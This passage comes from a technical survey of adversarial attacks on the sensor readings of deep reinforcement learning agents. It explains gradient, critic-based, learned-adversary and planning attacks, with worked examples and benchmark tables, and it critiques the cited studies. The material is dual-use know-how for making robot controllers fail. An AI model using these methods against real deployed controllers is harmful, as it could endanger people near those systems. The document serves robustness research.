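On the linear CartPole rule, PGD with enough steps ends at the same reading as FGSM, since the gradient is the same everywhere. The two can differ when the network bends. Suppose a policy reads one number *x* and pushes right whenever

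$$g(x)=0.01-x+3\max(0,\,x-0.02)$$

is above zero. The true value is *x* = 0 and the budget is 0.05. At zero the score falls as *x* rises, so FGSM raises *x* by the full 0.05. But the slope reverses at 0.02, and at 0.05 the score is 0.05, which is higher than where it started. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches *x* = 0.02 after two steps. The score there is −0.01 and the policy pushes left. A third step would overshoot and undo the success, so a careful attacker keeps the best reading found along the way.

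### Objectives for discrete actions

Huang and colleagues make the agent's preferred action less likely. If *a\** is the action that the policy prefers in the true state, their objective is

$$J(x)=-\log\pi(a^*\mid x).$$

They assume that the trained agent is good at its task, so that *a\** is the right action and almost any other is worse.

Attacking a DQN agent takes an extra step. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which action has the highest Q-value, so the gradient of the agent's choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values and changes smoothly with the input. They use these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of objective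 with PGD to attack their DQN agents.

Pattanaik and colleagues object that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. They define the worst action *a_w* as the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state, and maximise

$$J(x)=\log\pi(a_w\mid x).$$

Suppose a LunarLander agent rates its main engine at 10, its left engine at 9.5, doing nothing at 7 and its right engine at 2. An attack on the preferred action will probably make the agent fire its left engine, which is rated only 0.5 lower. Firing the right engine would do more harm because it is rated 8 lower, but an attack may be unable to make the agent choose it. Softmax gives the right engine a probability of about 0.02%. Even if the attack raised that a hundredfold, the main engine could remain the top choice and the attack would do no harm.

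Pattanaik and colleagues reduce this problem by testing several candidate readings. They compute the gradient once, try several random step lengths along it, and check which action the agent would take at each resulting reading. They evaluate each action in the *true* state and keep the reading that led to the lowest value. They call their objective "optimal" and prove that it maximises the probability of the worst action, but they do not prove that the resulting attack lowers the return the most.

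In CartPole the two objectives point in the same direction. With only two actions, making one less likely makes the other more likely.

### Lowering the critic's value

With continuous actions, the attacker can ask the critic how bad each possible action would be. The aim is to find the reading that leads to the lowest-valued action:

$$\min_{x\in B(s)}Q\big(s,\pi(x)\big).$$

In this formula, the policy receives the candidate reading *x*, but the critic has to evaluate the resulting action in the true state *s*, because the environment applies the action in *s*.

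Zhang and colleagues found a mistake here in the earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, whose gradient for DDPG agents has two terms:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}}_{\text{through the state}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s}}_{\text{through the action}},\qquad a=\pi(s).$$

The first term measures how the value would change if the robot really were in a different state, which an attack on observations cannot cause. The second term measures how a false reading changes the action, and how that action changes the value. Zhang and colleagues drop the first term by holding the critic's state fixed at *s*, and report that the corrected attack is more successful. The original attack used the true state when it compared its candidates, so the mistake affected only the direction in which it searched for them.

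The same confusion is worse for PPO agents, whose critic *V* takes no action as input. One attack finds the reading with the lowest *V(x)*. A reading with a low value does not necessarily make the agent act badly. If a CartPole agent's pole leans slightly to the right, a state with a larger lean to the right has a lower value, so an attacker who minimises *V(x)* exaggerates the lean. In the invented example, raising the pole's angle and angular velocity by 0.05 each lifts the score from 0.22 to 0.445, and the policy still pushes right, which is correct.

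An agent with continuous actions might overreact to the exaggerated reading, so this attack can still do some harm. Zhang and colleagues tried it on ordinary PPO agents. The attack cut the average return in Hopper from 3,168 to 1,799 but hardly affected Walker2d, where the return fell from 4,620 to 4,589. In Humanoid, the return was slightly higher under the attack than without it.

A more recent attack uses the corrected gradient in a single step. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call it FGM_QAC and apply it to a SAC agent that controls HalfCheetah:

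$$\hat s=s-\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x Q(s,\mu(x))}{\|\nabla_x Q(s,\mu(x))\|_2}\Bigg|_{x=s}.$$

Here μ is the mean of the agent's action distribution, and η is the ℓ2 size of the change. The software passes the gradient from the critic back through the policy, while treating the critic's own copy of the state as a constant. SAC suits this attack because it already trains a *Q* critic. Schott and colleagues use the attack to train agents and let its size vary from state to state. A second critic estimates how much return the agent would still get under each of 40 candidate sizes, so the attack can be weaker where a large change would make the task impossible.

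Attacks of this kind depend on the critic's slope, which may be uninformative. DDPG trains its policy to output the action with the highest critic value. If training succeeded perfectly and the best action lay inside the motors' range, the critic's slope at that action would be zero, and so would the gradient at the true state. Real policies are rarely that well optimised, but the attack's first step may still depend on a small, unreliable slope.

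### Moving the action as far as possible

Zhang and colleagues propose an attack that needs no critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the reading that changes the agent's action distribution the most. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their PPO agents draw actions from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ(*x*) and a covariance matrix Σ that is the same in every state. For these agents, the objective reduces to

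$$J(x)=\big(\mu(s)-\mu(x)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(x)\big).$$

This is a squared distance between two mean actions, in which the matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to motors whose commands normally vary little. A DDPG agent's policy is deterministic and has no Σ, so the attacker uses the ordinary squared distance.

Gradient search cannot start from the true state here. At *x* = *s* the two actions are identical, so the distance between them is at its minimum, zero, and its gradient is also zero. Suppose an agent sets the force on a cart to *w·x*, using the CartPole weights as *w*. After a change δ, the squared difference in force is (*w*·δ)² and its gradient is 2(*w*·δ)*w*. When δ is zero, the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the reading unchanged.

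Any small random shift solves this. If the first shift is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01), then *w*·δ = 0.012 and all four entries of the gradient are positive. PGD can then raise every input to its limit of 0.05, which changes the force by 0.26. A random start supplies such a shift once, before the first step. Zhang and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds fresh noise at every step:

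$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big[x^{(k)}+\eta\nabla J(x^{(k)})+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big].$$

The vector ξ contains random draws from a normal distribution, η is the step size, and a larger β means less noise. For ℓ∞ budgets, Zhang and colleagues add the noise to the gradient and keep only the sign of each component. The gradient is zero at the true state, so the first step moves each input up or down at random. In later steps, the noise helps the search leave minor local maxima.

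Schott and colleagues' attack, FGM_C, avoids the flat point differently. It chooses a random target action within 0.00005 of the action the agent would normally take, and computes which change to the reading would bring the agent's action closer to the target. It then moves the reading by the full budget in that direction. The target only sets the direction, which is random but always one that affects the agent's action.

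MAD does not measure whether the new action is harmful. In the example above, the opposite first shift would change the force by −0.26 instead of +0.26. Both changes have the same MAD score, although one weakens a push that the cart needs and the other strengthens it. With a dozen motors, a large change in the action may also fall mostly on motors that matter little at that moment.

### Robust Sarsa

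Robust Sarsa is the method by which Zhang and colleagues' attacker trains a new critic from the victim's behavior. The attacker runs the frozen policy without an attack and records each state *s*, action *a* and reward *r*, along with the next state *s′* and the next action *a′*. Those five items give the older Sarsa algorithm its name. The attacker then fits the critic to the records by minimising

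$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\,\text{near}\,a_i}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum is the ordinary Sarsa objective, which trains the critic so that its estimate for one step equals the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second sum, weighted by λ, is a smoothness penalty. For each recorded action, it penalises the largest change in the critic's estimate among nearby actions.

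The penalty matters because the attack relies on the critic's slope. The records contain mostly the actions that the policy prefers, so they provide little information about slightly different ones. A critic can fit the records well and still have steep, meaningless slopes between them, and following those slopes would lead the attacker in useless directions. Zhang and colleagues gradually widen the range of nearby actions during training. They also compute an upper bound on the largest jump instead of searching for it. After training, the attacker uses the critic to minimise *Q(s, π(x))* as before.

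Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended agents using Sarsa critics with and without the penalty. The table shows the agents' average return under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Victim | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,757 | 779 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 2,225 | 914 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 1,362 | 606 |
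| DDPG, Ant | 700 | 336 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 951 | 959 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −24.1 | −21.7 |

The InvertedPendulum agent, which balances a pole on a cart, also earns 1,000 when nobody attacks it. Attacks using the critic without the penalty did not reduce its return, while attacks using the smoother critic, trained with the penalty, reduced it by 91%. But the penalty weakened the attack on Humanoid and Reacher, and made almost no difference against the DDPG agent on Walker2d. Too strong a penalty could remove real differences between actions from the critic's estimates, along with the false ones.

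Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of λ and reported the critic that lowered the victim's return the most. Some of the advantage in the table may therefore come from having had several attempts. To choose a critic the same way, an attacker would have to try each one on the victim or on a copy of it.

### Changing only a few inputs

A sparse attack alters only the inputs that affect the output most. The two-input attack in the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues is a version of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It ranks the inputs using the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input.

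On the CartPole rule, the two most influential inputs are the pole's angle and its angular velocity. Lowering both by 0.05 reduces the score by 0.225, from 0.22 to −0.005, which is just enough to flip the action. Lowering the angle alone would leave the score at 0.07. Lowering both inputs reduces the score only slightly less than FGSM's 0.26, because the cart's position and velocity have little effect on this policy.

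Mohan and colleagues compared the three gradient attacks on LunarLander. They averaged the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the return without an attack, so a value of 1 means the attack did not lower the average return.

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, discrete actions | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC, continuous actions | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

They describe JSMA as the weakest attack on LunarLander. That is true for the DQN agent, but FGSM did less harm to the SAC agent. They also tested a PPO agent, which had learned the task so poorly that the attacks appeared to improve its return.

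Surprisingly, one step of FGSM harmed the DQN agent more than ten steps of PGD, possibly because of PGD's step size. Mohan and colleagues set it to ε/10, so an input can reach its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps, whereas FGSM moves every input to its limit. Also, a reading that scores better on the attacker's objective does not necessarily lower the return more, because the objective covers only one decision.

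The order is reversed for the SAC agent, possibly because the loss is flat at the starting point, as it is in MAD. FGSM takes only one step and would be stuck there, while PGD could escape by starting from a random point. This is a guess, because the formula Mohan and colleagues give does not specify the loss for each type of agent.

### Guessing at random

An attacker can search without gradients when the state vector has few inputs. Pattanaik and colleagues call this the naive attack. The attacker tries several random changes to the state vector, checks which action the agent would take after each one, and uses the critic to find which of those actions is worst in the true state. The attacker then feeds the agent the altered vector that led to that action.

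For the CartPole rule, if the attacker draws each of the four changes uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05, about one draw in 450 flips the action. Doubling the budget to 0.1 raises the rate to about one in seven. Moving every input by the full budget and choosing only the signs at random is more efficient. Four inputs allow 16 combinations of signs, two of which flip the action at a budget of 0.05, and a computer can test all 16 at once.

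The number of combinations doubles with each input. LunarLander has eight inputs and 256 combinations. Walker2d has 17 inputs and 131,072 combinations, which is too many to test at every time step on most hardware. For Humanoid, the number has more than 100 digits.

A random-sampling attacker draws many perturbations and keeps the one that is worst for the agent, whereas the random noise in most experiments is a single unchecked draw. Neither method needs gradients, but Pattanaik and colleagues' version of the sampling attack still needs the critic to compare the candidates.

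### Pattanaik and colleagues' tests on CartPole and Mountain Car

Pattanaik and colleagues compared four attacks on two small tasks, Mountain Car and CartPole. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent reads only the car's position and velocity. The attacked agents used double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates Q-values less. The CartPole network had three layers of 16 units.

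The gradient attack with tested step lengths lowered the return the most, followed by random sampling. Both lowered it more than the FGSM-style attack of Huang and colleagues and a fourth attack, which followed the gradient for several steps and used the final reading. Pattanaik and colleagues plot normalised return against budget, so the order of the attacks is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

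The CartPole result cannot support their claim that this ranking is evidence for their objective. CartPole has two actions, so their objective and that of Huang and colleagues give the same gradient direction, and the difference in results must come from the search. The two strongest attacks test candidates with the critic and keep the worst, while the two weaker ones use a single reading without testing it. Testing candidates may therefore explain the ranking better than the choice of objective, although the objective could have played a part in Mountain Car, which has three actions.

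The printed algorithms also give the attacks different limits. The sampling attack moves each input by at most half of ε. In CartPole, a typical draw has an ℓ2 length of about 0.58ε, so it rarely uses the whole budget. As noted in the previous section, the printed gradient attack leaves ε out of its step. If the software did the same, part of the gradient attack's lead came from larger changes to the inputs.

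In the same experiments, an older type of learner was less affected by the attacks than the deep networks were. It estimates Q-values with radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps spread evenly over the state space, and learns only the height of each bump. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that deep networks are more vulnerable because they are made of many flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so a small change in the reading can alter the output abruptly. The smoothness of the bumps is a plausible reason for the difference. But the curves show each agent's return as a share of what it earned without an attack, so a mediocre learner could keep a large share and still perform worse than an attacked network.

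### Five attacks on the same agents

Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on ordinary PPO agents, using the same ℓ∞ budget for all five on each task. The critic attack here is the flawed version that minimises *V(x)*. The last attack is a weighted sum of Robust Sarsa and MAD, using the weight that lowered the return the most. Each number is an average over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
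|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic, minimising *V(x)* | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa with MAD | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Hopper, random noise reduced the agent's return by 8%, MAD by 52%, and Robust Sarsa by 75%. The errors were the same size in each case, so most of the damage came from how the attacker chose them. Robust Sarsa also reduced the standard deviation of the return from 542 without an attack to 33, so nearly every episode went equally badly.

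In the Walker2d column, Robust Sarsa reduced the agent's return by 80%, while random noise, the critic attack and MAD each reduced it by about 3% or less. Tests with only those three attacks would have made the agent look robust at this budget. MAD did no more harm than random noise on this task, although it was nearly as strong as Robust Sarsa on Humanoid. The return under any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on the agent's return against the best possible attacker.

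All five attacks also choose each false reading without planning the next one. Robust Sarsa comes closest to planning, because its critic estimates the reward for the rest of the episode. But the attacker trains that critic on episodes without an attack, so it predicts the reward if the victim reads the true state from the next step onwards. An attacker who intends to falsify later readings too could do better by training a second agent to choose the whole sequence.

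## How does an attacker plan over a whole episode?

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where it would normally take the road. A small error in its heading sends it onto a gravel track, and a small error the other way sends it onto a riverside path. The table gives an invented return for the rest of the trip after each choice.

| Choice at the junction | Return if all later readings are true | Return if the attacker keeps altering readings |
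|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 8 |
| Gravel track | 6 | 5 |
| Riverside path | 9 | 0 |

Robust Sarsa trains its critic on episodes without an attack, so the critic assigns 9 to the riverside path and 6 to the gravel track. An attacker who relies on the critic sends the robot down the track and can then lower the return only to 5. An attacker who plans ahead chooses the path, which looks almost harmless, and steers the robot into the river a few steps later.

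Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found a similar gap in a six-by-six grid, where an agent loses one point for each step it takes to reach a goal corner. When the agent started from some squares, an attack modelled on that of Huang and colleagues only delayed it, and it still reached the goal within 11 steps. The best possible attack stopped the agent from ever reaching the goal when it started from the squares where that delay was longest.

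### The attacker's own decision process

Planning a sequence of false readings is a reinforcement learning problem in its own right. The victim's policy is frozen, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. In true state *s*, the attacker's action is the reading *ŝ* that it shows the victim. The victim responds with an action, the environment moves to the next true state, and the attacker earns the negative of the victim's reward. This gives a new Markov decision process with

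$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat r(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,r(s,a).$$

Here *r(s,a)* is the victim's average reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *ŝ* must lie in *B(s)*.

Russo and Proutiere set up the problem this way in terms of control systems, where an attacker may want something other than a low return. The attacker could earn a reward for steering the system into chosen states, making its output oscillate, or wasting energy. For wasting energy, they suggest a reward proportional to the square of the victim's action. Each aim changes only the reward in the attacker's decision process.

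By a standard result, a finite decision process of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. An attacker therefore gains nothing from randomness or from remembering earlier steps, as long as the victim is frozen and has no memory. If the victim has memory, the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory.

### The Bellman equation for the strongest attack

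Zhang and colleagues define the optimal adversary ν\* as the one that gives a fixed policy π its lowest possible value in every state. That value satisfies

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s')\right].$$

The equation differs from the one for a fixed adversary only in the minimum over *ŝ*. The next state's value on the right-hand side is also a value *under attack*, so the riverside path in the delivery example counts as 0 instead of 9.

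Zhang and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most *d* in any state, then applying the right-hand side to both gives functions that differ by at most γ*d*. So only one value function satisfies the equation, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

In the three-state example from the first section, the policy's value without an attack is 100. If we start from that value, each update multiplies it by 0.99, because the adversary can always induce an action that earns nothing. The value falls below 1 after 459 updates and keeps approaching the true answer of 0.

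The result is the worst case, because no attack within *B(s)* can lower the policy's value further. But calculating it requires the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, a list of all states, and an exact minimum over the readings in each *B(s)*. Dividing each of Walker2d's 17 inputs into just ten levels would produce 10¹⁷ states.

The calculation is feasible in a small grid. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a grid where the agent earns 1 at the target and loses 1 at each trap. The attacker may report any square next to the true one. Without an attack the agent walks straight to the target, but the optimal adversary makes it step into a trap repeatedly. The agent uses a table of actions instead of a neural network, so the failure comes from the plan itself, not from a network's sensitivity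 to small input changes. The paper gives the agent's return under attack as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted total, because the loss could not exceed 10 with the stated discount factor of 0.9.

### Training an adversary

For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a second neural network, which they train by reinforcement learning. The training repeats four steps:

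1. The adversary network reads the true state and outputs a change for every input.
2. The attacker adds the change to the state and clips the result to within ε of the true reading.
3. The frozen victim acts on the false reading, and the simulator returns the victim's reward *r* and the next true state.
4. The attacker records −*r* as the adversary's reward, and after a batch of such steps updates the adversary with PPO.

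This is a black-box attack because the attacker does not need the victim's weights or gradients, but it does need to run the victim many times with access to the true state and the reward. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would fall repeatedly in the process.

The method suits short state vectors because the adversary must choose one number for each entry in the observation. An adversary for Hopper chooses 11 numbers at each step, while one for an Atari agent would choose 28,224. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained such an adversary against a DQN agent that plays Pong from pixels, and the agent's score fell only from its usual 21 to 20. Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem by describing Pong with four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two bats. They let the attacker change one of the four by a single pixel, and after 500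 episodes of training the agent's score was close to the worst possible.

Zhang and colleagues tested their adversary on undefended PPO agents. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes. "Critic" is the attack based on Pattanaik and colleagues' work.

| Task | ε (ℓ∞) | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
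| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the learned adversary lowers the return about a fifth further than Robust Sarsa. The difference matters more on the other two tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, where Robust Sarsa brings the agent almost to a standstill, while the learned adversary makes it run backwards and earn a negative return.

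Random noise cut the agent's return on Walker2d by a third here, but by only 3% in the group's 2020 experiments at the same budget. The agents probably came from different training runs. For the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The numbers are therefore safer to compare within a row than between papers.

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they name this attack. Their adversary is a trained approximation to the mathematically optimal one, and like any reinforcement learning agent, it can settle on a suboptimal policy. They trained adversaries with several settings and reported the most damaging one. Later attacks on Hopper drove the return well below 636 with the same or a slightly smaller perturbation budget, so this adversary was not the worst case.

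Russo and Proutiere had already trained adversaries with DDPG in 2019, on smaller tasks and with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05. The learned adversary reduced a DQN agent's discounted return on Mountain Car by 50%, compared with 14.5% for a gradient attack. On CartPole the reductions were 16% and 6%. The learned adversary reduced a DDPG agent's return on LunarLander by 18%, while the gradient attack did not reduce it.

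They also tried each adversary on other agents trained for the same task and concluded that the attacks carry over well. On CartPole, the average loss across all agents was 17%, about the same as before. On LunarLander, it fell from 18% to 12%, so part of that attack was specific to one agent.

### PA-AD: choose the action first, then the reading

An adversary that outputs a false reading has to learn both which wrong action would hurt the victim and which reading would cause it. If the attacker has the victim's weights, a gradient search can find the reading. In Sun and colleagues' Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), a reinforcement learning agent called the "director" chooses the action, and the "actor" finds the reading by a search that involves no learning.

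For a robot with continuous actions, one step of the attack goes as follows. The director reads the true state and names a target action, such as a set of torques. The actor then searches *B(s)* for the reading whose resulting action is closest to that target:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{x\in B(s)}\|\pi(x)-\hat a\|.$$

The victim acts on this reading. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the director learns which targets most reduce the victim's reward over the rest of the episode.

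When the victim samples its action from a set of discrete actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, for instance from "left" towards "right". The actor then shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always shifts them to this limit, so having the director choose only a direction does not weaken the best possible attack.

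The CartPole example in which the force on the cart is *w·x* shows why this is easier to learn. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, an attacker's only effect is to change the force by at most 0.26 in either direction. An adversary that outputs readings has to learn four numbers to do this, but a director has to learn only one.

The saving is largest for Ant, which has 111 inputs and eight motors. Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with the earlier learned adversary by attacking PPO agents under the same budgets as in the previous table.

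| Task | Numbers the adversary outputs | Numbers the director outputs | Return, learned adversary | Return, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | −872 | −2,580 |

The abstract says PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks, but PA-AD did less harm than the learned adversary on HalfCheetah. The body of the paper says "in most cases", which fits the table.

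Sun and colleagues also prove that a perfect director working with a perfect actor would be an optimal adversary. The same is true of a perfect adversary that outputs readings directly, so neither method is better in theory. The differences in the table come from how well each one trained. The actor's gradient search is also imperfect and may miss the best reading.

### Copying the worst possible policy

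Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the adversary as *h* and treat the permitted adversaries as a space of functions:

$$\mathcal H=\{h:\ \|h(s)-s\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every state } s\}.$$

They ask which parts of this space the existing methods can reach, and whether those parts include the optimal adversary.

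An untargeted attack, such as MAD, pushes the victim away from its usual action at every step. Qiaoben and colleagues built a small grid where this cannot produce the worst outcome, because the route to the penalty includes a square where the attacker needs the victim to make its usual move. Similarly, the robot on the riverside path would keep walking until the path narrows without any interference, as the attacker wants, but an attack that changes every action might turn it back.

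Some attacks can leave a reading unchanged, which solves that problem. But if they use untargeted changes at the other steps, they cannot choose *which* wrong action the victim takes, so they can still miss the worst outcome, as a second grid shows. Targeted attacks do choose the action, and Qiaoben and colleagues prove that they can achieve everything the others can, assuming a budget large enough to induce any action.

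Qiaoben and colleagues also explain why earlier targeted attacks fell short. Those attacks score actions with the victim's ordinary Q-values, which assumes that the victim will perform about as well under attack as it normally does. Qiaoben and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic from the attacker's point of view and replace it with the optimistic assumption that the victim will do about as badly as the worst possible policy.

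The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a "deceptive policy" to earn as little reward as possible in the victim's environment. This is an ordinary training run with the reward reversed, and it requires neither the victim nor false readings. In the second, the attacker uses ten steps of PGD at each time step to find a reading that makes the victim act as the deceptive policy would in the true state.

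The victims were PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had released.

| Task | ε (ℓ∞) | No attack | Learned adversary | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | −493 | −841 |

The Walker2d budget is three times the one in the earlier tables, so the return of −30 does not show that this attack is stronger than PA-AD. Some rival attacks also seem to have been weaker than they could be. Robust Sarsa reduced Hopper's return to only 2,808 here, although Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to 794 with almost the same budget.

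The two-stage attack appears to need little training. Qiaoben and colleagues report 1,000 training steps for each deceptive policy on these robots. They presumably mean 1,000 updates, because 1,000 simulation steps would be a single full-length episode of Hopper.

The method works best when the budget is large enough for the victim to copy the deceptive policy closely, and the proof that it beats other attacks depends on this condition. Suppose the deceptive policy drives the robot into the river at a wide part of the path, where no permitted reading makes the victim turn. Making the victim copy that policy as closely as possible could then achieve nothing, while a director trained on the real victim could learn to wait for the narrow part.

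### Planning with a learned model

Another way to plan is to predict what the robot will do. Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, first train a network *f* to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then use the predictions to search for perturbations that bring the robot close to an unsafe target state, such as lying on the ground. In outline, the attacker simulates

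$$s_{k+1}=f\big(s_k,\ \pi(s_k+\delta_k)\big)$$

for several steps and adjusts the changes δ so that the predicted states move towards the target. Weng and colleagues tested the attack on Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid, and report that it lowered returns and drove agents into unsafe states more effectively than attacks without a model.

The attacker has to choose the target state. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) describes a similar attack on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. In one task, the target is a body height of zero. The paper gives no general procedure for choosing targets by hand, though one version of the attack learns a failure state from data. Training the model took a million recorded transitions for each environment.

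Looking a few steps ahead does not guarantee a stronger attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen et al., 2020) describes, in an appendix, a small test of a three-step attack that uses a learned model. The attacker predicts where the robot would be after three steps without interference, then looks for a perturbation that makes it end up somewhere else. The attack was about as strong as MAD, which does not look ahead. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that a better target and model could improve it. The victims had been trained to resist attacks, which may also have hidden a difference between the two attacks.

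A learned model can also reduce the access an attacker needs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of a robot at work. Without querying the victim, the attacker uses these to train a substitute policy, a model of the robot's movement, and a function that scores how close a state is to breaking a safety limit. At each step the attacker looks for a false reading that would make the substitute policy move the robot towards that limit, and sends it to the real controller. But the attack predicts only one step ahead and restarts its search at every step, so it would send the delivery robot down the riverside path only if the path already scored as dangerous.

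### When to attack

The optimal adversary already handles timing, because *B(s)* includes the true reading and the attacker can leave it unchanged. Timing becomes a separate question if the number of false readings is limited, perhaps because each one raises the risk of discovery. The Bellman equation needs only a counter for this. Write *Vₙ(s)* for the victim's value when the attacker has *n* false readings left, and

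$$U_n(s,x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_n(s')\right].$$

For *n* ≥ 1 the attacker then chooses the smaller of two numbers:

$$V_n(s)=\min\Big\{U_n(s,s),\ \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}U_{n-1}(s,\hat s)\Big\}.$$

The first is the victim's value if the attacker waits, and the second is the victim's value if the attacker uses one false reading now. Once the attacker has no false readings left, the victim acts on true readings.

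Published methods mostly use simpler rules. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) summarises two attacks on Atari agents by Lin and colleagues. The "strategically timed" attack selects when to interfere, and the "enchanting" attack lures the agent towards a chosen state. Qiaoben and colleagues point out that timed attacks were mostly designed to interfere less often rather than to do more harm.

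One simple signal is the gap between the victim's highest and lowest action probabilities. Russo and Proutiere use it while training their adversary, which follows the victim's gradient more closely when the gap is wide. This fits the CartPole example, where the decisions that are easiest to flip matter least. But the signal describes only the present decision, and it can't be computed for a robot that outputs torques, because the robot has no list of action probabilities.

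### Which inputs to alter

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, use planning to decide which inputs to change most. Their attack, AGMR, trains a network to label each input as critical or redundant, with the negative of the victim's reward as its training signal. An ordinary gradient decides whether each input goes up or down. The change to the state is

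$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\big[\beta M(s)+(1-\beta)(1-M(s))\big]\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J),$$

where *M(s)* is 1 for a critical input and 0 for a redundant one. The gradient comes from a point slightly away from the true state, to avoid the flat spot that also affects MAD.

The weight β depends on how much larger the gradient is for critical inputs than for redundant ones. The printed formula applies a sigmoid function to a fraction between 0 and 1, which keeps β between 0.5 and 0.73, although the paper says β approaches 1 when the critical inputs dominate. With the paper's budget of 0.125, a critical input would move by at most 0.091 and a redundant one by at least 0.034. The attack would alter every input and never use its full budget, unless the software differs from the formula.

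Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested AGMR on a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A PPO agent controlled the robot for up to four seconds on each of three terrains. The agent's 34 inputs are the body's height, orientation and velocities, and the angles and speeds of 12 joints. The table gives average rewards over ten episodes.

| Terrain | No attack | Random noise | Most damaging gradient attack | AGMR | Falls under AGMR |
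|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.777 | 0.623 | 4 |
| Hills | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.769 | 0.698 | 3 |
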